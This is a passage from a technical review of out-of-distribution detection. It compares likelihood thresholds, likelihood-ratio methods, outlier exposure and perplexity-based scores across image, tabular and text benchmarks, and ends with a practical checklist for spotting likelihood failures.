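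The complementary experiment would use a program that draws pictures under a strict rule, such as exactly two shapes per picture. Pictures with one shape would have a true density of zero, and they would have lower entropy because less can vary in them. If a Glow network trained on the program's output gave one-shape pictures a higher likelihood than two-shape pictures, error in the model alone would have caused the reversal.

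Suppose the program now breaks its rule once in a billion pictures. A training set of 50,000 pictures would almost certainly contain no exceptions, so the fitted network would be the same as before. But the true density would now also favour the pictures with one shape, provided their entropy is lower by more than about 30 bits. The same ranking, which was an error under the original program, would then be correct.

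## Likelihood ratios and the need to say what counts as novel

Even an exact density for the familiar data does not determine which inputs a detector should flag. Zhang and colleagues proved that for every score computed from a single input, there is some source of novel inputs that the score distinguishes from familiar data no better than chance.

The proof constructs such a source for any given score, even one that makes full use of the true familiar density:

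1. Draw a familiar input and keep only its score.
2. Consider all the inputs that have this score. Choose a group of them that holds some but not all of their probability, and reduce the group's share.
3. Draw a new input using the altered probabilities.

This source differs from the familiar one because it produces the chosen groups less often, but both sources have the same distribution of scores because the new source's scores come from familiar inputs. Whichever scores a detector rejects, it therefore flags the same share of inputs from both sources, and its AUROC is 0.5. The construction only requires that different inputs often share a score, which is hard to avoid when one number summarises thousands of pixel values.

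A detector that scores inputs by log-density can't detect a novel source that only moves probability around within level sets, which are sets of inputs with equal scores. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian in two dimensions, whose level sets are circles. The novel source draws from the same Gaussian but flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ. The distance from the centre stays the same, so neither Bishop's rule nor the typicality test can detect the change, even though the novel inputs fill only two of the four quadrants. In the extreme case where familiar inputs are fair coin flips, all sequences of the same length are equally probable, so likelihood can't detect any novel source, even one that always produces heads.

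A detector designed for the sign-flipping source could flag every input whose two coordinates have the same sign. It would catch all the novel inputs, with a false alarm rate of 50%. But it would be useless against a source that doubles both coordinates of every familiar input, because doubling doesn't change the signs. A density threshold with a false alarm rate of 5% would catch 47% of the doubled inputs.

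The theorem applies to inputs judged one at a time. In a batch of 20 inputs from the sign-flipping source, all would have matching signs, which happens in only about one in a million batches of 20 familiar inputs. The theorem also does not show that undetectable sources are common in practice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that comparing detectors is useful only once people have specified which novel sources the detectors should catch.

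### Learning a detector from familiar data alone

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) studied which restrictions on the familiar and novel distributions make detection possible. In their setting, a learner is given a collection of possible pairs, each with one familiar and one novel distribution. It receives samples only from the familiar distribution of one pair, and has to produce a rule that makes almost no errors on either distribution in that pair.

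| Assumption about the pairs | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| The supports are disjoint | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance apart | Yes |
| The supports are disjoint, and the familiar or the novel density can't change too abruptly | Yes |
| The supports are disjoint, and the familiar one is convex | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The supports are disjoint, the familiar one is convex, and the familiar data have a density | Yes |

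"Yes" means that the learner succeeds after finitely many samples, but how many it needs can depend on the pair.

The negative result for disjoint supports is relevant to the dispute about model error. A perfect density would separate photographs from house numbers perfectly if the two never overlap, but disjointness alone isn't enough to learn such a detector from samples. Any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many pairs of disjoint distributions, which differ over the rest of the space.

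Garov and Chaudhuri's basic learner accepts an input only if it could not be novel under any pair consistent with the training data. When the supports are more than a distance $\tau$ apart, this means accepting every input within $\tau$ of a training input. The rule never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as training inputs fill the familiar region.

In many dimensions, filling that region can take an enormous number of samples. Two samples from the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions are typically about 78 apart, while each is only about 55 from the centre. A distance threshold large enough to accept new samples would therefore also accept the centre. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, but they leave investigating those properties to future work.

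### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

If the density of novel inputs is also known, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best detector flags the inputs with the largest likelihood ratio $p_{\text{novel}}(x)/p(x)$.

The proof resembles the one for the smallest region that holds the data. Let $A$ be the region where $p_{\text{novel}}(x) \ge t\,p(x)$, and let $B$ be any other region with the same false alarm rate. Turning $A$ into $B$ means removing one part and adding another with the same familiar probability. The novel probability is at least $t$ times this amount in the removed part and at most $t$ times it in the added part. So $B$ can't catch more novel inputs than $A$.

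Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel inputs follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p(x)} = 10\,e^{-49.5x^2}.$$

The likelihood ratio exceeds 1 when $x$ is within 0.216 of zero. A test that flags these inputs catches 97% of the novel ones, with a false alarm rate of 17%. The lower-tail threshold with the same false alarm rate flags inputs more than 1.37 from zero. This cutoff is 13.7 standard deviations from the mean of the novel inputs, so the threshold catches about one in $10^{42}$ of them. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the ratio test still catches 47%.

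The advantage depends on having the right novel density. The test would accept an input of 50, even though no familiar input is likely to be that large. The table compares this test with two others. One is the lower-tail threshold, which is the ratio test for a constant novel density. The other assumes that the novel density is an equal mixture of the narrow bell curve and a uniform density between −10 and 10, and it also flags inputs whose ratio exceeds 1.

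| Assumed novel density | False alarm rate | Detection rate, narrow bell curve | Detection rate, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bell curve | 17% | 97% | 2% |
| Constant | 17% | 0% | 86% |
| Equal mixture | 16% | 93% | 78% |

The mixture does almost as well as the better specialist on each kind of novelty. This is encouraging for designers who aren't sure what to expect, although a mixture can only cover the possibilities someone thought to include.

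### One rule with different rivals

Zhang and Wischik use the lemma to connect methods that seem unrelated. When nobody knows the novel density, a designer can substitute another density $r(x)$, which they call an OOD proxy and which can be thought of as a rival to the familiar density. The detector then flags an input when

$$\log p(x) - \log r(x)$$

is low. Bishop's rule is the special case where $r$ is constant, and many later methods differ mainly in their choice of rival.

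Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made their rival from damaged training data. They had noticed that background pixels dominate the likelihood of an image. On FashionMNIST and MNIST, the likelihood from PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of pixels that were zero. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the familiar images.
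2. Replace a random share of the values in those images, usually 10% to 20%, with other values, and train a second model of the same design on the result.
3. Subtract the second model's log-likelihood from the first's.

The reasoning is that the damage destroys the objects but preserves general background statistics. If an image consists of an independent background $x_B$ and content $x_S$, the log-ratio splits into

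$$\log\frac{p(x_B)}{r(x_B)} + \log\frac{p(x_S)}{r(x_S)}.$$

When both models describe backgrounds equally well, the background term is close to zero, so the ratio depends mainly on the content. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.930 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Ren and colleagues also tested the method on DNA fragments of 250 letters. The familiar fragments came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the novel ones from 60 classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of G and C in a fragment, which varies between bacteria but isn't a reliable sign of novelty. The ratio was much less sensitive to this share, and it raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. The gain was smaller than on images, but the test is more realistic, because a classifier in use would be given DNA from bacteria discovered after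 it was trained.

Choosing how much damage to apply requires some information about what counts as novel. Ren and colleagues tuned the amount on OOD data that were not in the final test, such as NotMNIST letters for the FashionMNIST experiment. They also show that simulated OOD data can be used when no real examples are available.

### A compressor as the rival

Serrà and colleagues avoided training a second model by using a lossless image compressor. If the compressor turns an image into a file of $L(x)$ bits, the corresponding rival probability is $2^{-L(x)}$, and the log-ratio in bits becomes

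$$\log_2 p(x) + L(x).$$

This is the number of bits the trained model saves relative to the compressor. A familiar image should give a large saving, because the model has learned about images of its kind. A simple but unfamiliar image has a short code under both, so the saving is small.

A compressor was chosen because compressed size correlates strongly with likelihood. The correlation was weaker for models trained on FashionMNIST (−0.75 to −0.78) than for those trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compressed size alone had an AUROC of 0.077, almost the same as Glow's 0.083. The two scores differed more on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where compressed size had an AUROC of 0.414 and Glow 0.621.

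With Glow and a modern compressor called FLIF, the ratio raised the AUROC to 0.950 on SVHN, to 0.863 on CelebA, and from 0.582 to 0.736 on CIFAR-100. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose only slightly, from 0.526 to 0.535.

These figures are probably a little too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared novel images with the model's training images instead of held-out ones. With Glow, the ratio tended to score held-out CIFAR-10 photographs as more novel than training photographs, with an AUROC of 0.618, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Some of the apparent detection may therefore be due to overfitting.

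### A model of images in general

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) computed the likelihood ratio against a general model trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection from the web. Glow networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images ranked images by likelihood in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of networks. Most of the likelihood therefore reflects features common to all these image sets. Subtracting the general model's log-likelihood removes much of this shared part.

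To save time, they started training each familiar model from the general one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the ratio raised Glow's AUROC from 0.088 to 0.939 on SVHN and from 0.693 to 0.892 on LSUN, a set of scene photographs. CIFAR-100 remained difficult, rising from 0.517 to 0.668.

Users without a suitable general collection can use a version of the method that relies on Glow's structure. Glow sets aside part of its output at each of three scales, and the last scale captures more of the image's overall shape. Using only that scale's contribution to the log-likelihood, with no second model for comparison, gave 0.929 on SVHN and 0.600 on CIFAR-100.

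Zhang and Wischik also fit the restricted PixelCNN that predicts pixels only from close neighbours into this framework. Using it as the rival model in the ratio would cancel the local detail and leave the longer-range structure. Modelling that structure shortened the code for photographs but not for house numbers, so the average log-ratio is higher for photographs, which is the correct order.

Zhang and Wischik even write classifier-based detectors as ratio tests. If $H(x)$ is the entropy of a classifier's predicted labels, thresholding it is equivalent to thresholding the ratio of $p(x)$ to a rival distribution proportional to $e^{H(x)}p(x)$. This equivalence is not very informative, because almost any score can be written as a ratio in the same way. A description of the images that such a rival generates would help, but they know of no work on this.

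### Training on outliers instead

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep Bishop's threshold but change how the model learns. For density models, they add a penalty that compares a familiar image $x_{\text{in}}$ with an outlier $x_{\text{out}}$:

$$\max\{0,\; C - \log p(x_{\text{in}}) + \log p(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pixels. The penalty is zero when the familiar image's log-likelihood is at least $C$ higher than the outlier's. After this training, $p$ is no longer simply an estimate of the familiar density, because it also depends on the outliers.

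For CIFAR-10, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, with the CIFAR images removed. The AUROC of PixelCNN++ against SVHN rose from 0.158 to 0.758, although SVHN was not the source of the training outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues had more success with classifiers, which they trained to give every label equal probability on outliers. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average AUROC over several novel sets rose from 0.893 to 0.978. When the training outliers were images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and so became no better at detecting other novelties.

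Schirrmeister and colleagues combined both ideas by training their familiar model to give outliers a low likelihood ratio. This raised the AUROC from 0.939 to 0.986 on SVHN and from 0.668 to 0.845 on CIFAR-100. The gain on CIFAR-100 is large, but the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the dataset from which CIFAR-100 was drawn, so they were unusually similar to the novel set.

The table compares the main approaches with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set.

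| Approach | Model | SVHN, plain likelihood | SVHN, new score | CIFAR-100, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged training data | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.930 | – |
| Compressor (FLIF) | Glow | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| Compressor (FLIF) | PixelCNN++ | 0.083 | 0.929 | 0.535 |
| General image model | Glow | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.668 |
| General image model | PixelCNN++ | 0.126 | 0.944 | 0.635 |
| Outlier exposure | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 | 0.758 | 0.685 |

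All the ratio methods fix the best-known failure, but none of the approaches in the table reliably separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Because these two sets differ mainly in their subjects, this result suggests that the ratios correct for differences in texture and complexity more than they detect unfamiliar objects.

### When the rival is wrong

One objection to the alternatives to plain likelihood is that each relies on a guess about what novel inputs are like. The compressor ratio assumes that troublesome novel images are simpler than familiar ones, and Wang and colleagues found cases where this assumption does not help. With TinyImageNet as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.39 with an autoregressive model, which was better than plain likelihood's 0.28 but worse than guessing. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, an autoencoder's AUROC fell from 0.64 with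 plain likelihood to 0.39 with the ratio.

They also built a test from artificial images. The novel images showed objects from two ImageNet classes, and the familiar images were blends of the two. In one version, the novel images were slightly more complex than the familiar ones, as measured by the compressor, and the ratio failed completely with an autoregressive model.

The choice of compressor can matter as much as the choice of method. For a Glow network trained on FashionMNIST, Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC for detecting MNIST images of 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Without MNIST images to test on, someone could easily have chosen JPEG2000, which did no better than chance.

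Using a likelihood ratio can also make detection worse where plain likelihood already works well. Schirrmeister and colleagues note that the original tests of both ratios, one using a model trained on damaged data and the other using a compressor, left out such cases. When they used PNG as the compressor in a ratio with a Glow network trained on SVHN, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.983 to 0.744.

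Even a rival trained on suitable images can fail if the two models differ in which images they encode well. For a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10, using the general PixelCNN++ as the rival gave only 0.166 on SVHN, against 0.939 with the general Glow. PixelCNN++ encodes CIFAR photographs much more efficiently than Glow, but its advantage on SVHN's house numbers is smaller. Subtracting its log-likelihood therefore lowers the scores of the familiar photographs most. The ratio of the models' likelihoods matches the ratio of the true densities only if the models' errors cancel.

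Zhang and Wischik reply that the ratio is a principled method, not a patch for a broken one. Bishop's rule also needs a guess about novelty, but the guess is easy to overlook because a constant drops out of the formula. Their reply convincingly shows that leaving out the rival model doesn't avoid the need to guess, but it gives no reason to expect any particular rival to work on new kinds of input.

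An experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues on brain scans shows that a well-chosen comparison model improves detection. They treated one type of magnetic resonance image as familiar and three others as novel. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533. The likelihood ratio reached 0.683 when the comparison model was the model of web images, and 0.783 when it was a model trained on all four types of scan.

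That last rival had learned from familiar scans as well as novel ones, which in principle does no harm. If a share $\beta$ of the rival's data is familiar and the rest comes from the novel density $q$, then

$$\frac{r(x)}{p(x)} = \beta + (1-\beta)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

This ranks inputs exactly as $q(x)/p(x)$ does. A designer can therefore use unlabelled data from where the detector will operate, as Scott and Blanchard proposed, without first removing the familiar inputs. However, such data contain only novelties that have already occurred.

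### Whether detectors answer the right question

Li and colleagues criticize OOD detection more broadly. Most of their paper concerns detectors built on classifiers. These detectors usually measure either how uncertain the classifier is about an input's label or how far the input's features (the numbers a network computes just before choosing a label) are from those of the training data. They argue that neither quantity indicates whether an input comes from a different distribution, and that no small adjustment can fix this.

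They trained one network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, a task that doesn't require learning how cats differ from dogs. The network's features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and a standard distance score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. For larger networks, they trained a linear classifier directly on the features of familiar and novel images. Even with novel images to train on, the classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, so the features did not contain all the necessary information in a usable form.

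Uncertainty about the label fails in a different way. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, each with a valid label, so a classifier is often unsure which label to choose even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to distinguish such photographs from images of categories outside the training set, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled many dogs as trucks.

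They object to density models for the same reason that motivates the ratio test. The density $p(x)$ alone does not determine how probable it is that an input is novel, and unlike the ratio, it changes when the inputs are re-encoded.

A model that fits the familiar data better can be worse at detecting novel inputs. In a simple example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and novel inputs follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. The model is a normal density with variance 1 and an adjustable mean. A mean of 0 fits the familiar data perfectly and gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the mean towards minus infinity makes the fit arbitrarily bad but raises the AUROC towards 0.921, the highest possible, because the model then ranks larger inputs as more novel. Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA.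 As the flows fit the faces better, their detection of CIFAR-10 images did not improve steadily and eventually got worse.

They also criticize outlier exposure. It helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect most sets of unfamiliar objects, but not MNIST digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as training outliers. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar kinds of objects that were photographed or processed differently. Users may prefer a classifier that classifies such images correctly to one that flags them. For instance, a scan from a new hospital comes from a different distribution, but a doctor would usually want a diagnosis rather than a warning.

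Li and colleagues therefore recommend deciding first whether the aim is to detect a change or to cope with it. For detection, they still consider an "anything else" label the most natural remedy for classifiers, though they acknowledge that representative training examples for it are often unavailable. In autonomous driving, for example, the unfamiliar inputs are different each time. A designer without such examples still has to choose an alternative to compare the likelihood against, even if it is only a constant.

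## Density thresholds on tables, text and learned features

Most of the failures described so far involve image pixels. The lower-tail threshold works well on tables, but it can fail even more completely on text than on images of house numbers.

### Tables

Kirichenko and colleagues tested two tabular datasets and found that novel rows received lower likelihoods on average, but with a lot of overlap. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) ran a much larger test on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public benchmark. They trained a flow called NICE on half of the normal rows in each dataset, then scored the other half and all the anomalies. They compared its likelihood with 13 other detectors, six classical and seven based on deep learning.

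Likelihood had the highest average AUROC, at 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next-best method. Likelihood ranked ninth or lower on only 6% of the datasets, and its AUROC was below 0.5 on only one, yeast, where it was 0.465. These figures are somewhat inflated for every method, because Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings to maximise its average AUROC on the same datasets.

Kim and colleagues argue that a low AUROC may only mean that a dataset is hard. They therefore call a result "counterintuitive" only if it meets two conditions:

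- The share of rival detectors that beat the likelihood is greater than some number $\beta$.
- Each of those rivals beats it by more than some margin $\gamma$.

No table met the definition at any of the values tried, which ranged from 8/13 to 12/13 for $\beta$ and from 0.3 to 0.6 for $\gamma$. On the yeast table, only seven of the 13 competing methods did better, one of them by just 0.0002, and eight of the 13 also scored below 0.5.

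The second condition is too strict, because one mediocre rival can keep a real failure from being counted. Kim and colleagues' own example is CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Glow has an AUROC of 0.064 and other methods score over 0.9. If the rivals included PixelCNN++, which scored 0.158 in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, the smallest margin would be 0.094 and the best-known reversal would no longer count. The plain count of one reversal in 47 is better evidence. The conclusion doesn't depend on the definition, since no rival beat the likelihood by more than 0.166 on any table.

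Kim and colleagues attribute the method's success on tables to low dimension and weak correlation between features. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features. They prove that when novel inputs have low enough entropy for a reversal, a bound on the novel inputs' likelihood advantage grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, much as it did for the two bell curves.

To test this on images, they reduced each image to fewer, roughly independent components and trained RealNVP flows on those. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and SVHN as the novel one, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. With CelebA as the familiar set, it rose from 0.121 to 0.471. Using fewer components weakened the reversal but did not undo it, even at 30, which is an ordinary number of features for a table. Conversely, the likelihood worked well on the widest table, reaching an AUROC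 of 0.875 with 1,555 features. Low dimension alone therefore can't explain the results.

To measure correlation, they estimated how many independent directions the data vary in and divided that by the number of features. The ratio was at most 2% for the image sets (about 11 directions out of 3,072 numbers for CIFAR-10) but between 39% and 81% for four of the tables. This fits the finding that flows rely on correlations between neighbouring pixels, which unfamiliar images also have. The evidence among the tables is weaker, because 82% of the 28 tables where the likelihood ranked third or lower had a ratio below one half, but this means little without the same figure for the other 19.

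Neither property determines whether anomalies have lower entropy than normal rows, as the theorem requires. A simpler explanation may be that anomalies in tables tend to be more varied than normal rows, or to have values outside the usual range. Kim and colleagues left out raw genomic data, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated features, so their result shouldn't be extended to such tables.

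### Learned features

A detector can also fit its density to features that a trained network computes from an image. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the 512 features that ResNet-18 classifiers compute for each image, then converted it into a continuous flow to obtain a likelihood. They compared this method with six of the best detectors in OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, using the same classifiers for all of them.

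The table shows average AUROCs for the likelihood, for a Gaussian that treats the features as independent, and for one of the six detectors, which flags images whose features are far from their nearest neighbours in the training set. "Near" sets resemble the familiar images, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10. "Far" sets include house numbers and textures.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Diffusion likelihood | Gaussian | Nearest neighbours |
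|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the feature likelihood had an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.091 for the pixel diffusion model of Heng and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.865 and 0.521. The feature likelihood's AUROC was at least 0.5 on all 17 pairs of image sets, so moving from pixels to features removed the reversal in these tests.

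It did not guarantee detection, though. At a false alarm rate of 5%, thresholding the likelihood detected 74% of house numbers when the familiar set was CIFAR-10. When the familiar set was ImageNet-200, which has 200 ImageNet classes, it detected only 7% of the near images, hardly more than the 5% that random flagging would detect.

The density model is probably to blame for the ImageNet-200 result, since even the simple Gaussian did better on the same features. Järve and colleagues suspect that their network was too small for 200 classes. The nearest-neighbour detector did better still, and it is arguably a density threshold too. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, explain that a large distance to the nearest training points means a low estimated density, so thresholding the distance amounts to assuming that novel inputs are uniformly distributed in feature space. (The detector first scales each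 feature vector to length 1, so it measures density in slightly different coordinates.)

In principle, that assumption is no safer for features than for pixels. Lin and Gu improved on the plain distance by subtracting a second distance, to Wikipedia text, which turns the score into a likelihood ratio. On four sets of user requests, at a 5% false alarm rate, this lowered the average share of novel requests missed from about 17% to 15%. The gain is small because the plain distance already worked well.

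Choosing a network also means assuming which differences make an input novel. A classifier keeps the information that distinguishes its labels and can discard the rest, and no density fitted to its features can separate two images whose features are the same. Classifier features suit benchmarks where "novel" means an unfamiliar kind of object, but they can hide other differences. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, the features of dogs overlapped with those of cats.

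Kim and colleagues also tested NICE on ten sets of image and text features. It beat every other deep detector on nine of them, but its AUROC varied widely, from 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features to 0.584 on SVHN features and 0.501 on film reviews, which is about chance.

Another option is to change the density model's training objective. Ordinary training maximises the average log-likelihood, which can leave some familiar inputs with very low likelihoods. In *Quantile-Based Maximum Likelihood Training for Outlier Detection*, Taghikhah, Kumar and colleagues (2023) instead trained a flow on classifier features to raise a low quantile of the log-likelihoods, such as the 5% quantile. They report better detection than earlier methods that use no outliers in training.

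This objective fits Bishop's rule well. Because the total probability is 1, the region where the density is at least $t$ has a volume of at most $1/t$. If that region must hold 95% of familiar inputs, the highest possible $t$ comes from a flat density on the smallest such region, which is the region the rule is meant to accept.

### Text

Most language models are autoregressive, like PixelCNN, so the likelihood of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). Since each probability is at most 1, the likelihood can only fall as a text gets longer. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the log-likelihood is −30 nats for a text of 10 tokens and −599 nats for one of 200.

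Perplexity corrects for length by averaging over the $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Both texts in the example have a perplexity of 20. Bits per dimension is a similar average, but the images in each experiment were all the same size, so averaging didn't affect their ranking. Texts vary in length, so averaging can determine the result.

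*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested the likelihood without this correction. It also tested a ratio that compares a pretrained model with a copy fine-tuned on the familiar text. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| Familiar text | Novel text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
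| Newsgroup posts | single sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Requests to assistants (ROSTD) | other requests | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| Requests to assistants (CLINC150) | other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Text messages | spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| Enron emails | spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |

The first result is worse than most of the failures on images. A sentence from a film review had a higher likelihood than a newsgroup post in more than 99% of pairs. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the posts being much longer. They use the pretrained model's symbol when they write the likelihood, so the score may come from a model that was not fine-tuned on the familiar text. If so, the result would be only a loose test of the rule, but length would affect a fine-tuned model too.

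Likelihood outperformed the likelihood ratio on text messages. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters, which makes their messages improbable under both models, so much of the signal cancels in the ratio. The pretrained model represents novel text well only if that text is ordinary language. Deliberate misspellings are closer to what Bishop's rule assumes, although likelihood may also have benefited if the spam messages were longer.

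Perplexity removes the advantage of short texts but favors repetitive ones. A text of 20 tokens, each with a negative log-likelihood of 3 nats, has a perplexity of 20. Adding 20 predictable tokens at 0.1 nats each lowers the perplexity to 4.7, even though it also lowers the likelihood of the whole text.

Arora, Huang and He (2021) found this effect in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on familiar text and used its perplexity as the score. One familiar dataset was MNLI, which consists of sentence pairs. The AUROC was 0.196 when the novel pairs had "and true is true" added five times to the first sentence, and 0.045 when the second sentence repeated most of the first but contradicted it with an antonym. They warn that attackers could use repetition to get past such a detector.

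Perplexity did much better at detecting changes of topic or style. Across 12 such pairs of datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.680 to 0.989, and it beat a classifier's confidence on 11 of them. It was weaker when the novel texts were of the same kind but from new categories. For news stories from unfamiliar sections, its AUROC was 0.602, against 0.789 for the classifier's confidence. This resembles the difficulty of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 by pixel likelihood.

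A related score is the perplexity of a model's output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested this score on a model trained to summarise BBC articles. It detected articles from CNN and the Daily Mail with an AUROC of 0.424. A common mistake by the model was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that could easily have low perplexity. Using distances between features of the outputs instead raised the AUROC to 0.944. Output perplexity measures the model's confidence in its answer rather than the density of the input, so this result is only indirect evidence about Bishop's rule.

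Researchers still use perplexity as a measure of unfamiliarity, partly because the training data of most language models are not public. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) does so to study how models represent whether statements are true. To validate the measure, the paper uses OLMo, a family of models with public training data. It also repeats its main analysis with counts of short word sequences instead of perplexity and reaches the same conclusions. These checks support perplexity as a rough measure across many statements, but not as a reliable detector for individual inputs.

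*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) uses low perplexity as evidence that text is not out-of-distribution. The paper studies why chat models give much poorer answers when told to avoid commas or the word "the". Detailed answers that obeyed such bans had 1.15 times the perplexity of ordinary answers under Llama and 1.51 times under Mistral, in 20 pairs per model. The authors conclude that the poor answers are not caused by such text being improbable.

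The small ratios support that conclusion, but they can't show that the text is familiar, because house numbers would pass the same test under an image model. Perplexity, like bits per dimension, also makes differences look small. Over 200 tokens, a perplexity ratio of 1.51 is a gap of 82 nats in log-likelihood.

### When to use the rule, and a quick check

A lower-tail threshold is a reasonable choice under conditions like these:

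- Novel inputs are likely to be more varied than familiar ones or to fall outside their usual range. Smyth's antenna faults and the misspelled spam probably did.
- The data have a modest number of features without strong correlations, like most of the 47 tables.
- Inputs are similar in length and complexity. Likelihood worked on short requests to assistants but failed when the novel texts were much shorter than the familiar ones.
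- Any learned features distinguish the kinds of novelty that matter, and the density model detects test outliers better than a simple Gaussian does. The diffusion model failed this comparison on ImageNet-200.
- Nobody is trying to fool the detector, since adding a repeated phrase can be enough to lower perplexity.

Users can check for the best-known failures without collecting any novel data:

1. Plot a histogram of the log-likelihoods of held-out familiar inputs and mark the cut-off.
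2. Score some artificially simple inputs. For images, try a constant colour and blurred or low-contrast copies of familiar images. For text, try a very short message and a single phrase repeated many times. For tables, try a row with every feature at its median.
3. See where these inputs fall in the histogram, especially whether they lie beyond its upper end.
4. Look at the familiar inputs in both tails to see what they have in common, such as plain backgrounds or short length.

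Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow network would fail this check immediately, since it gave a grey square a far higher likelihood than photographs.

A row of median values will often score high even on a suitable table, so the size of the gap between its score and those of familiar rows matters. Under a standard Gaussian with ten features, the most likely 1% of familiar rows score within 1.3 nats of the peak, so a score near the peak is not unusual. With 3,072 features, the cutoff for the most likely 1% is more than 1,400 nats below the peak, and a score near the peak is a clear warning.

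If the simple inputs lie beyond the upper tail of the histogram, a second cut-off there will catch them but will also raise more false alarms on simple familiar inputs. If they lie in the middle, no cut-off on the likelihood can separate them from familiar data, and the detector needs a different score or different features.
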